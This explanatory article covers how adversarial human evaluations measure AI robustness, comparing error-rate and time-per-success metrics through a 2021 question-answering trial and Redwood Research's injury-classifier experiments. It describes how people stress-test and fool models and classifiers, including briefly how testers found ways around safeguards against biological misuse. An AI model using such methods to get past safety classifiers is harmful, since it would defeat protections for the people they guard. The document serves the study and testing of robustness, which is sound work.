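# Adversarial human evaluation: measuring robustness gains with people who try to break a model, and how the number of evaluators changes the result

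## What an adversarial human evaluation is and what counts as a robustness gain

An adversarial human evaluation measures how robust an AI model is by having people interact with it live and try to make it fail. The experimenters record how often, or how fast, they succeed. Researchers have run such evaluations on question-answering systems, on classifiers that screen text for offensive or violent content, and on the safeguards meant to stop chatbots from giving dangerous help. Usually the aim is to find out whether a change to a model has made it harder to break, and by how much.

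Suppose a company has version A of a question-answering model and a retrained version B. It pays 40 people to try to break them, 20 for each version. Each person writes 20 questions that a careful reader could answer from an accompanying passage, trying to make the model get them wrong. They see the model's answer to each question before writing the next. The company then has 400 attempts on each version, and has to judge which version was more robust and by how much.

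Each of the 40 is an *evaluator*, a person who tries to make the model fail. The *judge* decides whether an attempt succeeded, and may be another person or software. The *evaluator pool* is all the evaluators whose attempts enter one measurement, here 20 people for each version. The *robustness gain* is the difference or ratio between the two versions' scores on the same measure of how hard they are to break.

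Random assignment means that chance decides which version each evaluator attacks. Without it, the more skilful evaluators might be concentrated on one version, and their skill would look like a difference between the models.

### Why accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide

The company could have saved money with a *fixed test set*, a set of inputs written in advance and given unchanged to every model. Most such sets consist of ordinary inputs, and the score is an average over them, so a rare kind of failure barely changes it. Suppose the model always fails on a type of question that makes up one in 10,000 user questions. A random sample of 5,000 user questions has about a 60% chance of containing none of that type, but an evaluator who suspects the weakness can write such a question on the first try.

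A system can do far worse on adversarial questions than on standard ones. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, studied Quizbowl, a trivia contest for school and university teams. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of human experts 475–200 on regular questions. It then lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions that trivia enthusiasts had written to defeat a simpler system. In a separate test, human players got 89.7% of the new questions right, against 84.2% of standard ones, so the new questions were no harder for people.

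Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, found a similar result with a classifier for offensive messages. It did well on a standard collection of Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers then tried to get five offensive messages past it, with two tries for each, and succeeded with 4.56 on average.

Two models can also perform about equally well on ordinary inputs and differ under attack. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) compared four classifiers that each missed only 2 or 3 of 2,447 passages describing an injury, yet paid contractors took about twice as long to fool the last as the first. General capability is also a weak guide to robustness. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability benchmarks account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist attacks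 on their safeguards (R² = 0.097).

Average performance on ordinary inputs still matters, because most users are not trying to break anything. If evaluators succeed on 20% of their attempts, that does not mean users will meet a failure one time in five. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who describe a platform for live attacks on language models in *Dynabench*, concede that people trying to fool a model tend to write unnatural text. They would ideally test on both kinds of input to capture the average case and the worst case.

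### Three families of measure

The simplest measure is failures per attempt. If the judge confirms 80 breaks in the 400 attempts on version A and 40 in the 400 on version B, the rates are 20% and 10%. Work on AI safeguards usually calls this figure the *attack success rate*, but the term is ambiguous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates mostly give the share of attack *goals* that somebody achieved, where a goal is one particular thing the attacker wants from the model. If one of ten attempts at a single goal succeeds, the rate is 10% when counted by attempts and 100% when counted by goals.

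*Time per success* is the total time spent attacking a model divided by the number of confirmed successes. Suppose the 400 attempts on version A took 40 hours and produced 80 successes, an average of 30 minutes per success. On version B, the obvious tricks no longer worked, the evaluators thought longer about each question, and their 400 attempts took 60 hours. These produced 40 successes, an average of 90 minutes per success.

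Finally, the company can check whether anyone in the pool broke the model. Here at least one person broke each version, so this measure shows no gain.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per attempt | 20% | 10% | half the rate |
| Time per success | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | three times as long |
| Did anyone succeed? | yes | yes | none |

All three rows describe the same 800 attempts. The first matters most to a company that expects a small but steady number of attacks and can tolerate some failures. The second matters more if attackers have limited patience or have to be paid. If a single failure would be a disaster, or if everyone else can copy one person's successful attack, only the last row could be very reassuring, and here it is not reassuring at all.

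Real evaluations can also show a large gain in time per success but none by the any-success measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured the expert time needed to find a general way around safeguards against biological misuse. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. However, AISI's testers still found a general way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

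In statistics, an *estimand* is the real-world quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive under a new treatment and 40% under the old one. If the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three, comparing them doesn't show which treatment is better, however many patients took part, because the two figures estimate different things.

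One published comparison of two automated attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but it scored the methods by different rules. The higher figure in effect counted a goal as achieved if any of 392 responses from the model was a failure, while the lower one used a single response per goal. This difference alone can produce a gap of that size. If each response has a 1% chance of being a failure, 392 independent responses have a 98% chance of including at least one.

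*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on one fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, according to a summary by the trade site ExecutiveGov. The same distinction applies to a pool of evaluators. The 20% for version A describes exactly what these 20 evaluators did, but its accuracy as an estimate of what other people would do depends on who the evaluators were and how many took part.

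### Difference and ratio

Once the measure is settled, an evaluation can report the gain as a ratio or as a difference. A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 2% to 1% both halve the failure rate, but the first is a drop of ten percentage points, which prevents 100 failures in every 1,000 attempts, while the second is a drop of one point, which prevents 10.

Measuring time per success reverses which change looks larger. If every attempt takes six minutes, a fall in the success rate from 20% to 10% raises the time per success from 30 minutes to 60, and a fall from 2% to 1% raises it from 300 minutes to 600. The first change is ten times larger in percentage points, but the second is ten times larger in minutes. The ratio is two in all cases, which is a good reason to report it. The two original numbers should appear with it, because the ratio alone doesn't show whether a break now takes one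 hour or ten.

Either form of the gain also needs an estimate of how much chance could have changed it. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured number, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. For version A's 20%, the interval would run from about 16% to 24% if the 400 attempts were independent.

### From collecting data to comparing models

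The format of adversarial human evaluation comes from computer security. Dinan and colleagues trace it to a 2016 contest in secure programming and a 2017 adaptation in which one group of researchers built language systems and another wrote examples to expose their faults. Wallace and colleagues then showed trivia writers a model's guesses while the writers typed, and 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. The purpose of these attacks was to give researchers a dataset of hard examples for testing or training, and any figures on how difficult the model was to attack were a by-product.

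Those by-products are still suggestive. Dinan and colleagues retrained their classifier on each round of successful attacks, and the crowdworkers' average score fell from 4.56 out of five to 2.56 and then to 1.6. For a fourth round, the researchers retrained it again but also gave the workers more to work with by letting them place their message inside a conversation, where an innocent sentence can become an insult. The score rose to 2.89.

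In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. The share of examples that were confirmed model errors fell from 18% in the first round to between 8% and 9% in the next two. They recommend the error rate as a way to judge a model, but only "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". Across their own rounds, however, pay went up as the task got harder, the limit on tries rose from five to ten, and the third round added new kinds of text, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the models.

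Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected 36,000 reading-comprehension questions written against three models of increasing strength. Workers beat the weakest model 59.4% of the time, the middle one 47.1% and the strongest 44.0%. But a batch of up to five successful questions took longest against the middle model, at 722 seconds on average, compared with 686 for the strongest and 552 for the weakest. The strongest model was therefore the hardest to beat by success rate and the middle one by time, although the gaps between those two models are small.

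In the 2021 Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues proposed using the error rate under live human attack as a metric in its own right, rather than treating it as a by-product. They counted only errors that another person had confirmed. The rate ranged from 33% to 44% across their first four tasks, but they warned against comparing the tasks because the interfaces and the models under attack differed. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues used the Dynabench platform to attack a model that answers questions about images and was close to human level on the usual test. People needed about five tries and four minutes for each confirmed success. This study, too, mainly aimed to build a harder test set.

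*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reported an experiment of a kind that earlier work lacked, in which evaluators tested several models at the same time, under the same rules, with models assigned at random. It was the first, to its authors' knowledge, to compare models explicitly by their confirmed error rate under attack. A change in training data halved that rate, from 17.6% to 8.8%, while scores on fixed sets of adversarial questions rose by only two to five points.

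## Counting failures per evaluator: the 2021 trial of question-answering models

The halved error rate in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* came from a trial in which 135 evaluators wrote 3,092 questions for four models. The design is simple enough to copy, and the paper includes enough detail to recompute the robustness gain in several ways and see how much the result changes.

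### The four models

All four models were versions of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model. Each was trained to answer a question by marking a stretch of words in a short Wikipedia passage, but they differed in their training data.

The *base model* was trained on SQuAD, a standard collection with 87,599 training questions that people wrote without trying to fool a model. The *adversarial-data model* was trained on the same questions plus 30,000 that Bartolo and colleagues had collected for *Beat the AI*, each of which had fooled one of three earlier models. Collecting and checking the *Beat the AI* dataset cost about $27,000, and the researchers wanted to get more use out of it without paying for more human work.

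The researchers therefore trained a question generator on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions. A program picked likely answers from a passage, and the generator wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then answered each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept the question unchanged. If at least two agreed on some other answer, that became the official answer, and if no two agreed, the researchers discarded the question. The *synthetic-data model* trained first on 314,811 questions made this way, then on all the data used to train the adversarial-data model. The *extended model* also trained on another 1.5 million synthetic questions, about other Wikipedia passages, in its first stage.

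### The procedure, step by step

The researchers recruited evaluators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted people in Canada, the UK and the US who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 98%.

A hash of each evaluator's identifier determined which model that person would attack. A hash turns an identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. Evaluators therefore could not choose an easy model, and anyone who came back the next day got the same model again, so they could not carry tricks from one model to another.

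Evaluators then went through an onboarding phase to get used to the interface. Without it, some of the early questions would have measured how quickly people learned the interface. After onboarding, each evaluator had to ask at least five questions. The passages came from the test portion of the data, so none of the models had been trained on them.

The researchers hid the model's identity from evaluators, since people who know they face the "improved" version may try harder or give up sooner. They paid $0.20 for every question and a $0.50 bonus for every confirmed model error. The bonus gave evaluators a reason to try to beat the model, and requiring confirmation meant that bad questions earned no bonus. The base pay was the same for all four models to keep the incentives equal, but they were not quite equal in practice because a bonus is harder to earn against a more robust model. Evaluators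 earned an average of about 31 cents a question against the base model and 23 cents against the synthetic-data model.

In *Beat the AI*, workers could not submit their questions until they had beaten the model a certain number of times. This rule suits a project that wants hard questions, but it hides most of the failed attempts to beat the model. In the 2021 trial, evaluators could submit questions the model got right, and those questions counted in the denominator of the error rate.

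Each evaluator could write at most 50 questions, so that a few productive people would not dominate the result. Against the synthetic-data model, an evaluator who reached this limit supplied about 6% of all the questions.

Finally, an expert checked every question that had apparently fooled the model. One clear error involved a passage in which Edward the Confessor invites "his brother-in-law Eustace II, Count of Boulogne" to court. The base model answered "Count of Boulogne" when asked who the brother-in-law of Eustace II was. Other published examples are more doubtful. In one passage, Tesla moves to Budapest to join the Budapest Telephone Exchange, works at the Central Telegraph Office until the exchange is running, and then becomes the exchange's chief electrician. An evaluator asked which company Tesla worked for in Budapest and gave the telegraph office as the answer. The adversarial-data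 model named the telephone exchange, which is also defensible, but the example appears among the questions that fooled it.

The expert did not check the questions that the model answered correctly. The researchers had checked a sample of 50 of these and found them all valid. With a sample that small, up to about 6% of such questions could plausibly be invalid, but removing them from the denominator would barely change the error rate.

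The software can also score a wrong answer as right. Kiela and colleagues, whose Dynabench platform hosted the trial, describe a rule that compares the words in the model's answer with those in the evaluator's. In *Beat the AI* the model won if the overlap score was above 40%, so "New York City" would pass for "New York". Under the same rule "Henry VII" would pass for "Henry VIII", because half the words match. DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), which gives the rules for a contest held on the platform that year, told participants how to flag a question if the interface had missed a real error. A trial that checks only the reported successes can't recover the ones the software missed, though it can remove false ones.

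### Two ways to average the failures

The trial's basic measure is the *validated model error rate*, or vMER: the share of evaluators' questions that the model got wrong, counting only errors that a second person confirmed. Suppose there are k evaluators, and evaluator i writes nᵢ questions, of which eᵢ are confirmed errors. Then

vMER = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

The researchers preferred the *macro-averaged* version, mvMER. It takes each evaluator's own error rate and averages those rates, so that every evaluator counts equally:

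mvMER = (e₁/n₁ + e₂/n₂ + … + eₖ/nₖ) / k

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla write ten questions each. Ana and Ben each find one confirmed error, and Carla, who is better at this, finds four. Both measures give 20%. Now suppose Carla continues to 50 questions and finds 21 confirmed errors in total. The model is the same, and her rate has hardly changed, from 40% to 42%.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | vMER | mvMER |
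|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla writes 10 questions | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Carla writes 50 questions | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 21 of 50 | 32.9% | 20.7% |

The vMER has risen by almost 13 points because one person had more time to attack the model. If Carla had attacked version A of a model and someone less keen had attacked version B, the difference in vMER would partly have reflected the difference in their enthusiasm.

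The mvMER gives an evaluator who stops after five questions the same weight as one who writes 50, even though a rate based on five questions is very rough. With 32 evaluators, one additional lucky success by a five-question evaluator moves the mvMER by 0.6 points. In a pool of 820 questions, the same success moves the vMER by only 0.1 points.

The vMER estimates how often the model fails on questions from such a pool of people, where those who send more questions count for more, while the mvMER estimates how often it would fail against a typical person from the pool. The mvMER fits this trial better because the trial randomly assigned people, rather than individual questions, to models. The researchers say they use it to "eliminate annotator effect as a potential confounder", which slightly overstates what it does. Equal weighting removes the effect of some people submitting more questions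 than others, but one model could still draw more skilful people by chance.

### The results

| Model | Evaluators | Questions | Seconds per question | vMER | mvMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 705 | 97.4 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| Adversarial-data | 40 | 798 | 95.9 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic-data | 32 | 820 | 112.6 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| Extended | 30 | 769 | 85.2 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The whole trial took about 84 hours of evaluators' time and, at the stated rates, cost a little over $800 in pay, not counting onboarding, platform fees or the expert's work.

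The researchers emphasise the comparison between the adversarial-data model and the synthetic-data model. The improvement was 2.0-fold by mvMER and 2.3-fold by vMER, which fell from 15.5% to 6.7%. Both measures fell by 8.8 percentage points, so anyone reporting the gain as a difference would not notice that the choice of average mattered.

The time column provides a third measure of the gain: the time per success, which is the average time per question divided by the vMER. It is about 10 minutes for the adversarial-data model and 28 minutes for the synthetic-data model. The gain is 2.7-fold on the same questions because evaluators facing the harder model also spent longer on each attempt.

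For every model except the base model, the vMER is lower than the mvMER. This can only happen if the evaluators who wrote more questions tended to have lower success rates. The pay may be part of the reason. Someone paid 20 cents a question can earn steadily by quickly writing many easy questions, few of which would fool the model. Tiredness would produce the same pattern.

All three ratios are based on fairly few errors. The percentages correspond to about 124 confirmed errors for the adversarial-data model and 55 for the synthetic-data model, spread over 72 people, so the true ratio could differ noticeably from any of the three.

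### What fixed tests showed for the same models

The researchers also scored the models on the three fixed test sets from *Beat the AI*. Each set began as 1,000 questions written to defeat one of three models, which were, from weakest to strongest, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives exact-match accuracy on these sets and on ordinary SQuAD questions. Exact-match accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer was identical to the official one.

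| Model | Ordinary questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | mvMER (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 84.1 | 48.6 | 30.9 | 15.8 | 20.7% |
| Adversarial-data | 84.4 | 59.6 | 54.8 | 41.7 | 17.6% |
| Synthetic-data | 88.8 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 46.7 | 8.8% |
| Extended | 89.0 | 62.7 | 59.0 | 46.8 | 12.3% |

The synthetic data raised the score on the hardest set from 41.7% to 46.7%, a gain that looks small beside the halving of mvMER. The researchers concluded that gains on fixed sets "may be underestimating the effect on model robustness" when people interact with a model directly.

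The same table shows the opposite pattern for the human adversarial questions. Adding them raised accuracy on the hardest set by 26 points, from 15.8% to 41.7%, but lowered the mvMER by only three, from 20.7% to 17.6%. In the live trial, most of the improvement came from the synthetic data, whereas on the fixed tests most of it came from the human adversarial data.

Part of this depends on how the changes are measured. The live error rates started much lower, so the share of errors that each change removed is a fairer comparison than points of accuracy.

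| Change to the training data | Errors removed, hardest fixed set | Errors removed live, by mvMER | Errors removed live, by vMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding human adversarial questions | 31% | 15% | 28% |
| Adding synthetic questions | 9% | 50% | 57% |

The fixed set understates the effect of the synthetic data under either way of averaging. The evidence that it overstates the effect of the human data is much weaker, because the overstatement almost disappears under vMER and chance alone could explain a three-point fall in mvMER.

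The 26-point rise is nevertheless suspect because of how the hardest set was built. Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that one RoBERTa model, trained on SQuAD, had got wrong, so that model scores zero on the set. When they retrained it on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, it scored 16.1% on average. The base model in the 2021 trial is in effect another retrained copy, which explains its score of 15.8%. Because that starting score was artificially low, almost any change in training would have raised it somewhat.

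Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) included these test sets among those they studied in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They found that questions written to fool a particular model are harder for all models but show signs of being disproportionately hard for that one. They had few datasets of this kind and were cautious about the conclusion.

The training data is probably a bigger problem. Bartolo and colleagues collected the 30,000 training questions and the fixed test questions using the same instructions, the same requirements for workers, the same three models to beat, and different passages from the same source. A model trained on those questions therefore gets practice in the style of the test. Their results fit this explanation. Adding just the 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model of a different design, raised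 RoBERTa's accuracy on the hardest set from 16.1% to 31.9%. Adding the 10,000 written against RoBERTa raised it to 34.7%, which is only slightly better. So most of the benefit did not come from correcting RoBERTa's particular weaknesses.

It could still have come from a real improvement in reading. Training on questions written against BiDAF, rather than on ordinary questions, also raised RoBERTa's word-overlap score on a separate dataset, DROP, from 39.4 to 55.4. That is some evidence of a general skill, although DROP's creators had also used BiDAF to make their questions hard. Unlike a fixed test, a live evaluator can also see a familiar trick fail and try something else.

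The fixed set may have shown so little benefit from the synthetic data because there was little room for improvement. When Bartolo and colleagues had other people answer the hardest questions, only 58.7% of the answers matched the official ones exactly, partly because it is often unclear where an answer should begin and end. The adversarial-data model scored 17 points below that human score, and the synthetic-data model scored 12 points below it. The synthetic data therefore reduced the gap by 29%, which is more than the 9% reduction in errors measured against a perfect score but still well below the reduction in the live trial.

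The live questions may also have been less unusual than those in the fixed sets. The evaluators could submit anything, and the models answered most of it correctly, whereas the fixed sets consist only of questions that some model had failed. The column for ordinary questions follows the live results better than the hardest set does, since it barely changes with the human adversarial data and then rises clearly with the synthetic data. If many of the live errors were on fairly normal questions, a model trained on another 300,000 questions would make fewer of them. With four models this is only a guess, but the researchers could test it by having people rate how unusual each live question was.

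None of these explanations fits the extended model well. It matched or slightly beat the synthetic-data model on every fixed set, but people broke it more often by both averages. Evaluators may have found a weakness that the fixed questions don't test. The difference may also be due to chance variation in the evaluators or the models. The fixed scores are averages over six training runs, whereas the evaluators attacked one selected copy of each model, so the live trial is weaker evidence about the training methods.

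In a talk abstract for the DADC Workshop (2022), Sam Bowman, one of Phang's co-authors, argued that adversarial collection is useful for live head-to-head comparisons, but that it is "essentially impossible" to use it to build fixed benchmarks for comparing future models.

### The same measure with other evaluators and other rules

The synthetic-data model's 8.8% error rate may depend partly on how the trial was run. In a follow-up study, *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) again paid crowdworkers a bonus for beating a model trained with synthetic data, and the vMER was 1.86%. They suggest two main reasons for the difference: the new model was built on ELECTRA, a stronger language model than RoBERTa, and they controlled the validation more tightly, with three people checking every question. The passages were also new.

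Looser validation would affect the measured robustness gain as well as the error rates. Suppose that, for each model, two in every 100 questions in the 2021 trial were false successes, as the Tesla question might be. Removing them would lower the vMERs from 15.5% and 6.7% to 13.5% and 4.7%, and raise the improvement from 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold.

The 2022 contest used vMER to rank teams of question writers rather than models. Each team wrote 100 questions against the same model, and the team with the highest vMER won. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes the first-placed entry, from a group of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin. The model got 62% of their questions wrong, pending the organisers' validation. The team had studied the model beforehand, which the rules allowed. Up to about ten people worked on a question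 together, spending five to ten minutes on each passage and skipping passages that looked unpromising.

A crowdworker earning 20 cents for a question that took a minute and a half could do none of this. The models also differed, so the gap between 62% and 8.8% doesn't measure skill alone. But the gap does make it risky to assume that the twofold gain would hold for a different pool of evaluators. If the synthetic data mainly removed errors that crowdworkers find in 90 seconds, a prepared team might find the two models almost equally easy to fool.

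## Timing how long a break takes: the injury-classifier experiments

In the 2021 trial, each question was one attempt, so the researchers could divide failures by questions. That doesn't work when an evaluator keeps editing one text and sees the model's score change after every edit, because it is unclear where one attempt ends and the next begins. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem in 2022 and measured the time per success instead. Their models had 304 million parameters, which was small even then, so the minutes they reported are mainly of historical interest, but the design would work just as well with larger models.

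### The task and the four classifiers

The researchers built a system to continue fan fiction, in which a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected the fourth if someone got hurt in it. Injury stood in for a catastrophe that an AI system must never cause. The definition of injury covered any new harm to a person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death. It also covered any sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

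The researchers trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled passages of fan fiction. They then ran three rounds of attacks and trained a new classifier after each, adding that round's passages to the training data and keeping those from earlier rounds. For every passage they added, they removed an ordinary one, so every classifier had the same amount of data.

| Classifier | Passages added in the latest round | Injuries missed on the ordinary test set |
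|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 2 of 2,447 |
| Manual | 1,492 that contractors wrote from scratch | 3 of 2,447 |
| Paraphrase | 12,514 that the language model GPT-3 reworded | 2 of 2,447 |
| Final | 4,904 that contractors rewrote with an editing aid | 2 of 2,447 |

The editing aid highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

A classifier that rejected every sentence would be impossible to break but useless. Each classifier estimated the probability that a passage contained a new injury, and rejected the passage if that probability was above a cut-off. The researchers chose the strictest cut-off at which readers still liked the surviving sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. The cut-offs were around 0.2%, and every classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, so a classifier couldn't take longer to break simply because it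 rejected far more than another.

### Random assignment by the day

Each working day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier to attack. They kept the total time on each classifier about equal and did not tell contractors which one they were facing.

Ziegler and colleagues had the same contractors attack different classifiers on different days, whereas each evaluator in the 2021 trial attacked only one model. Sharing contractors across classifiers reduces the risk that one classifier draws the more skilful people by chance, but contractors can reuse tricks they learned on one classifier against the next. Ziegler and colleagues assigned classifiers by the day partly because contractors who switched every few minutes would not have had time to learn each one's weaknesses.

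A passage counted as a success if the classifier accepted it and two other contractors agreed that it contained an injury. A third contractor settled disagreements. The time per success included time spent on passages that contractors abandoned.

### Why they fixed the time and not the number of examples

The researchers decided against asking for the same number of examples against each classifier and timing how long that took. Their concern was that some contractors might be relatively strong against one classifier and weak against another, which could have biased the comparison.

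Suppose Dana and Eli attack two classifiers. Both need 20 minutes per success against classifier A. Against classifier B, Dana has found a trick and needs 10 minutes, while Eli needs 60.

| | Dana's time per success | Eli's time per success | Overall, six successes each | Overall, two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Classifier B | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 35 minutes | 17 minutes |

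Classifier B looks much harder to break than A if each evaluator must produce six successes, but slightly easier if each works for two hours. Under the six-success quota, Eli spends six hours on B and two on A, so his difficulties with B largely determine the result.

With equal time, everyone's success rate counts equally. If k contractors each spend time T on a classifier and contractor i has sᵢ confirmed successes, then

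time per success = kT / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

This is the same as averaging the contractors' hourly success rates and inverting the result. It resembles the mvMER, which also averages one rate per person. The estimated time still depends heavily on the fastest contractors, since Dana had 12 of the 14 successes against classifier B. That is appropriate if the company wants to know how many breaks a group of attackers would find in a given number of hours, but it would be a poor guide to how long a typical attacker needs.

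A time limit also ensures that the experiment ends, whereas contractors might never fill a quota against a very robust model. If nobody succeeds, the researchers can still report how many hours of attack the model withstood.

### The results

The main experiment used the editing aid. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and final classifiers without the aid. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

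| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the editing aid | 13 minutes [12, 14] | 26 minutes [24, 29] | 13 minutes | 2.0 |
| Without it | 20 minutes [16, 24] | 44 minutes [31, 67] | 24 minutes | 2.2 [1.5, 3.5] |

The aid cut the time contractors took to break the baseline classifier by about a third, and the final classifier by about two fifths. The ratio between the two classifiers' break times was nearly the same with and without the aid, though the unaided interval is too wide to rule out a real change. Measured in minutes, the gain from the baseline to the final classifier was almost twice as large without the aid.

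That interval is wide because the unaided experiment was small. If successes were independent, 25 of them, or less than 20 hours of work, would give a range of roughly 31 to 67 minutes. A ratio based on so few successes also tends to be slightly too high. With the aid, contractors submitted 1,584 passages against the four classifiers together, and the judges confirmed 84% of them, or about 1,330.

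In the abstract on the proceedings page of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Ziegler and colleagues report that the time without the aid tripled, but in the conference paper they report that it doubled, from 20 minutes to 44. Both ratios lie inside the interval of 1.5 to 3.5. The paper is the better version to cite because only it gives the times in minutes.

The number of people who produced the successes matters as well as the number of successes. If a few contractors produced most of them, the intervals could be too narrow to predict how a new group would perform. The project's labelling work was concentrated in this way, with 25 of more than 100 people supplying over 95% of the labels, but those figures do not cover the timed attacks.

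### Why the ordinary test set showed no difference

The ordinary test set contained 100,033 passages, of which 2,447 (2.4%) described a new injury. A classifier that missed two of these could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. With a 30-fold range, the researchers could not have detected a halving or doubling of the miss rate. To detect a halving reliably, they would have needed perhaps ten times as many passages, possibly more.

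At least two people labelled every passage in the test set, which would take more than 550 hours even at ten seconds a label. The 1,330 successful attacks in the main timing experiment took 13 to 26 minutes each, or between 290 and 580 hours in total. For roughly similar effort, the attacks revealed a twofold difference that the ordinary test missed entirely.

But the two experiments measured different things, so the doubling is not evidence that the final classifier would miss fewer injuries in ordinary use. There were too few misses to tell whether it would, and several were ambiguous, such as a remark that a character "didn't look so good" the last time the speaker saw him, which might mean that he was hurt or only drunk. The researchers judged only one miss to be clearly an injury, and the final classifier caught it where the first three had not.

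### Did training remove weaknesses or move them?

If training fixes one weakness and creates another, evaluators may need time to find the new one, and the model will look more robust than it is. Ziegler and colleagues checked for this by giving the successful passages from the main experiment to all four classifiers. The final classifier caught many of the passages that had fooled earlier ones, but the passages that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. So the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

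Switching contractors between classifiers could also have shortened the baseline time more than the final time, raising the final-to-baseline ratio. A trick found against the final classifier would probably work against the baseline classifier, but a trick learned on the baseline would often fail against the final classifier. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it balances the order of the classifiers but not how useful each one is as practice for the others. The researchers could check by comparing only the first classifier that each contractor attacked, although this would leave much less data.

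### Borderline successes

A barely noticeable injury and a gruesome death count equally in the time per success. To compare the successes themselves, one researcher rated ten successful passages per classifier from 1 to 10 for how serious and clear the injury was, without knowing which classifier each passage had fooled. The average was 6.0 for the baseline classifier and 4.6 for the final one. Each average has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the drop may be due to chance.

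The doubling in time per failure found, if real, may understate the gain against serious failures. Suppose one in five failures found in the baseline classifier were serious, but only one in 20 in the final one. The average time to find a serious failure would then have risen from 65 minutes to 520, an eightfold gain.

A misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels made the problem worse. The judges usually had an "Unsure" option, but for these passages they had to choose "Yes" or "No", so many doubtful passages counted as successes. Leaving those out would lengthen all the times, and would lengthen the final classifier's time most if its successes were the most doubtful.

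The contractors' instructions also encouraged borderline passages. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that ran the project, explained this later in 2022 in a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Contractors were supposed to lower the classifier's estimate as much as possible while keeping some injury in the passage, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury hard to notice.

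A member of the research team, using the same editing aid, looked for a serious failure and found one in about 40 minutes. A character in the passage unmistakably dies, yet the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. One success doesn't give an average, and he knew the classifier and the aid unusually well. But 40 minutes is not much longer than the 26 minutes contractors averaged per success, and most of their successes were borderline. The contractors' results therefore show only that these people, with these instructions, seldom produced serious failures, not that such failures were rare or hard to find.

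### How much of the gain was real

Redwood Research also suspected that much of the doubling came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' passages and becoming more likely to flag anything written that way. Many contractors kept reusing simple tactics they had found. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting passages with the aid, so contractors had little reason to try anything else. The test of the final classifier then used the same aid and the same kind of contractors that had produced its training data.

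A quick follow-up analysis fits this suspicion. Contractors had judged that most of a held-out set of such rewrites contained an injury, but the final classifier gave more than 99% of the set less than a 50% chance of containing one. It had evidently not learned to recognize the injuries in these passages. Because the cut-off was near 0.2%, however, a slight rise in its estimate for anything in a familiar style would be enough to reject many more of them.

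The gain was about as large when contractors worked differently, without the aid, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But the training data also included 1,492 passages that contractors had written without the aid, plus thousands of paraphrases, so the classifier could have learned that style too.

Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, had already called the results "a little bit disappointing" when Filan interviewed him in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He thought the classifier had improved against the kinds of attack it had trained on, but probably not much against others. He also regretted using the same broad definition of injury for training and evaluation. A broad definition gives the classifier a safety margin in training, but he would have preferred to evaluate it on a narrow set of unmistakable failures. Redwood Research added a note to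 its original project announcement, calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

A new group of contractors could have tested whether the final classifier had mostly learned to recognise a particular style of attack. They would use a different editing aid or none, have no contact with the earlier group's tactics, and spend equal time attacking the baseline and final classifiers. If the final classifier had mostly learned a style, the new group would take about as long to break it as to break the baseline.

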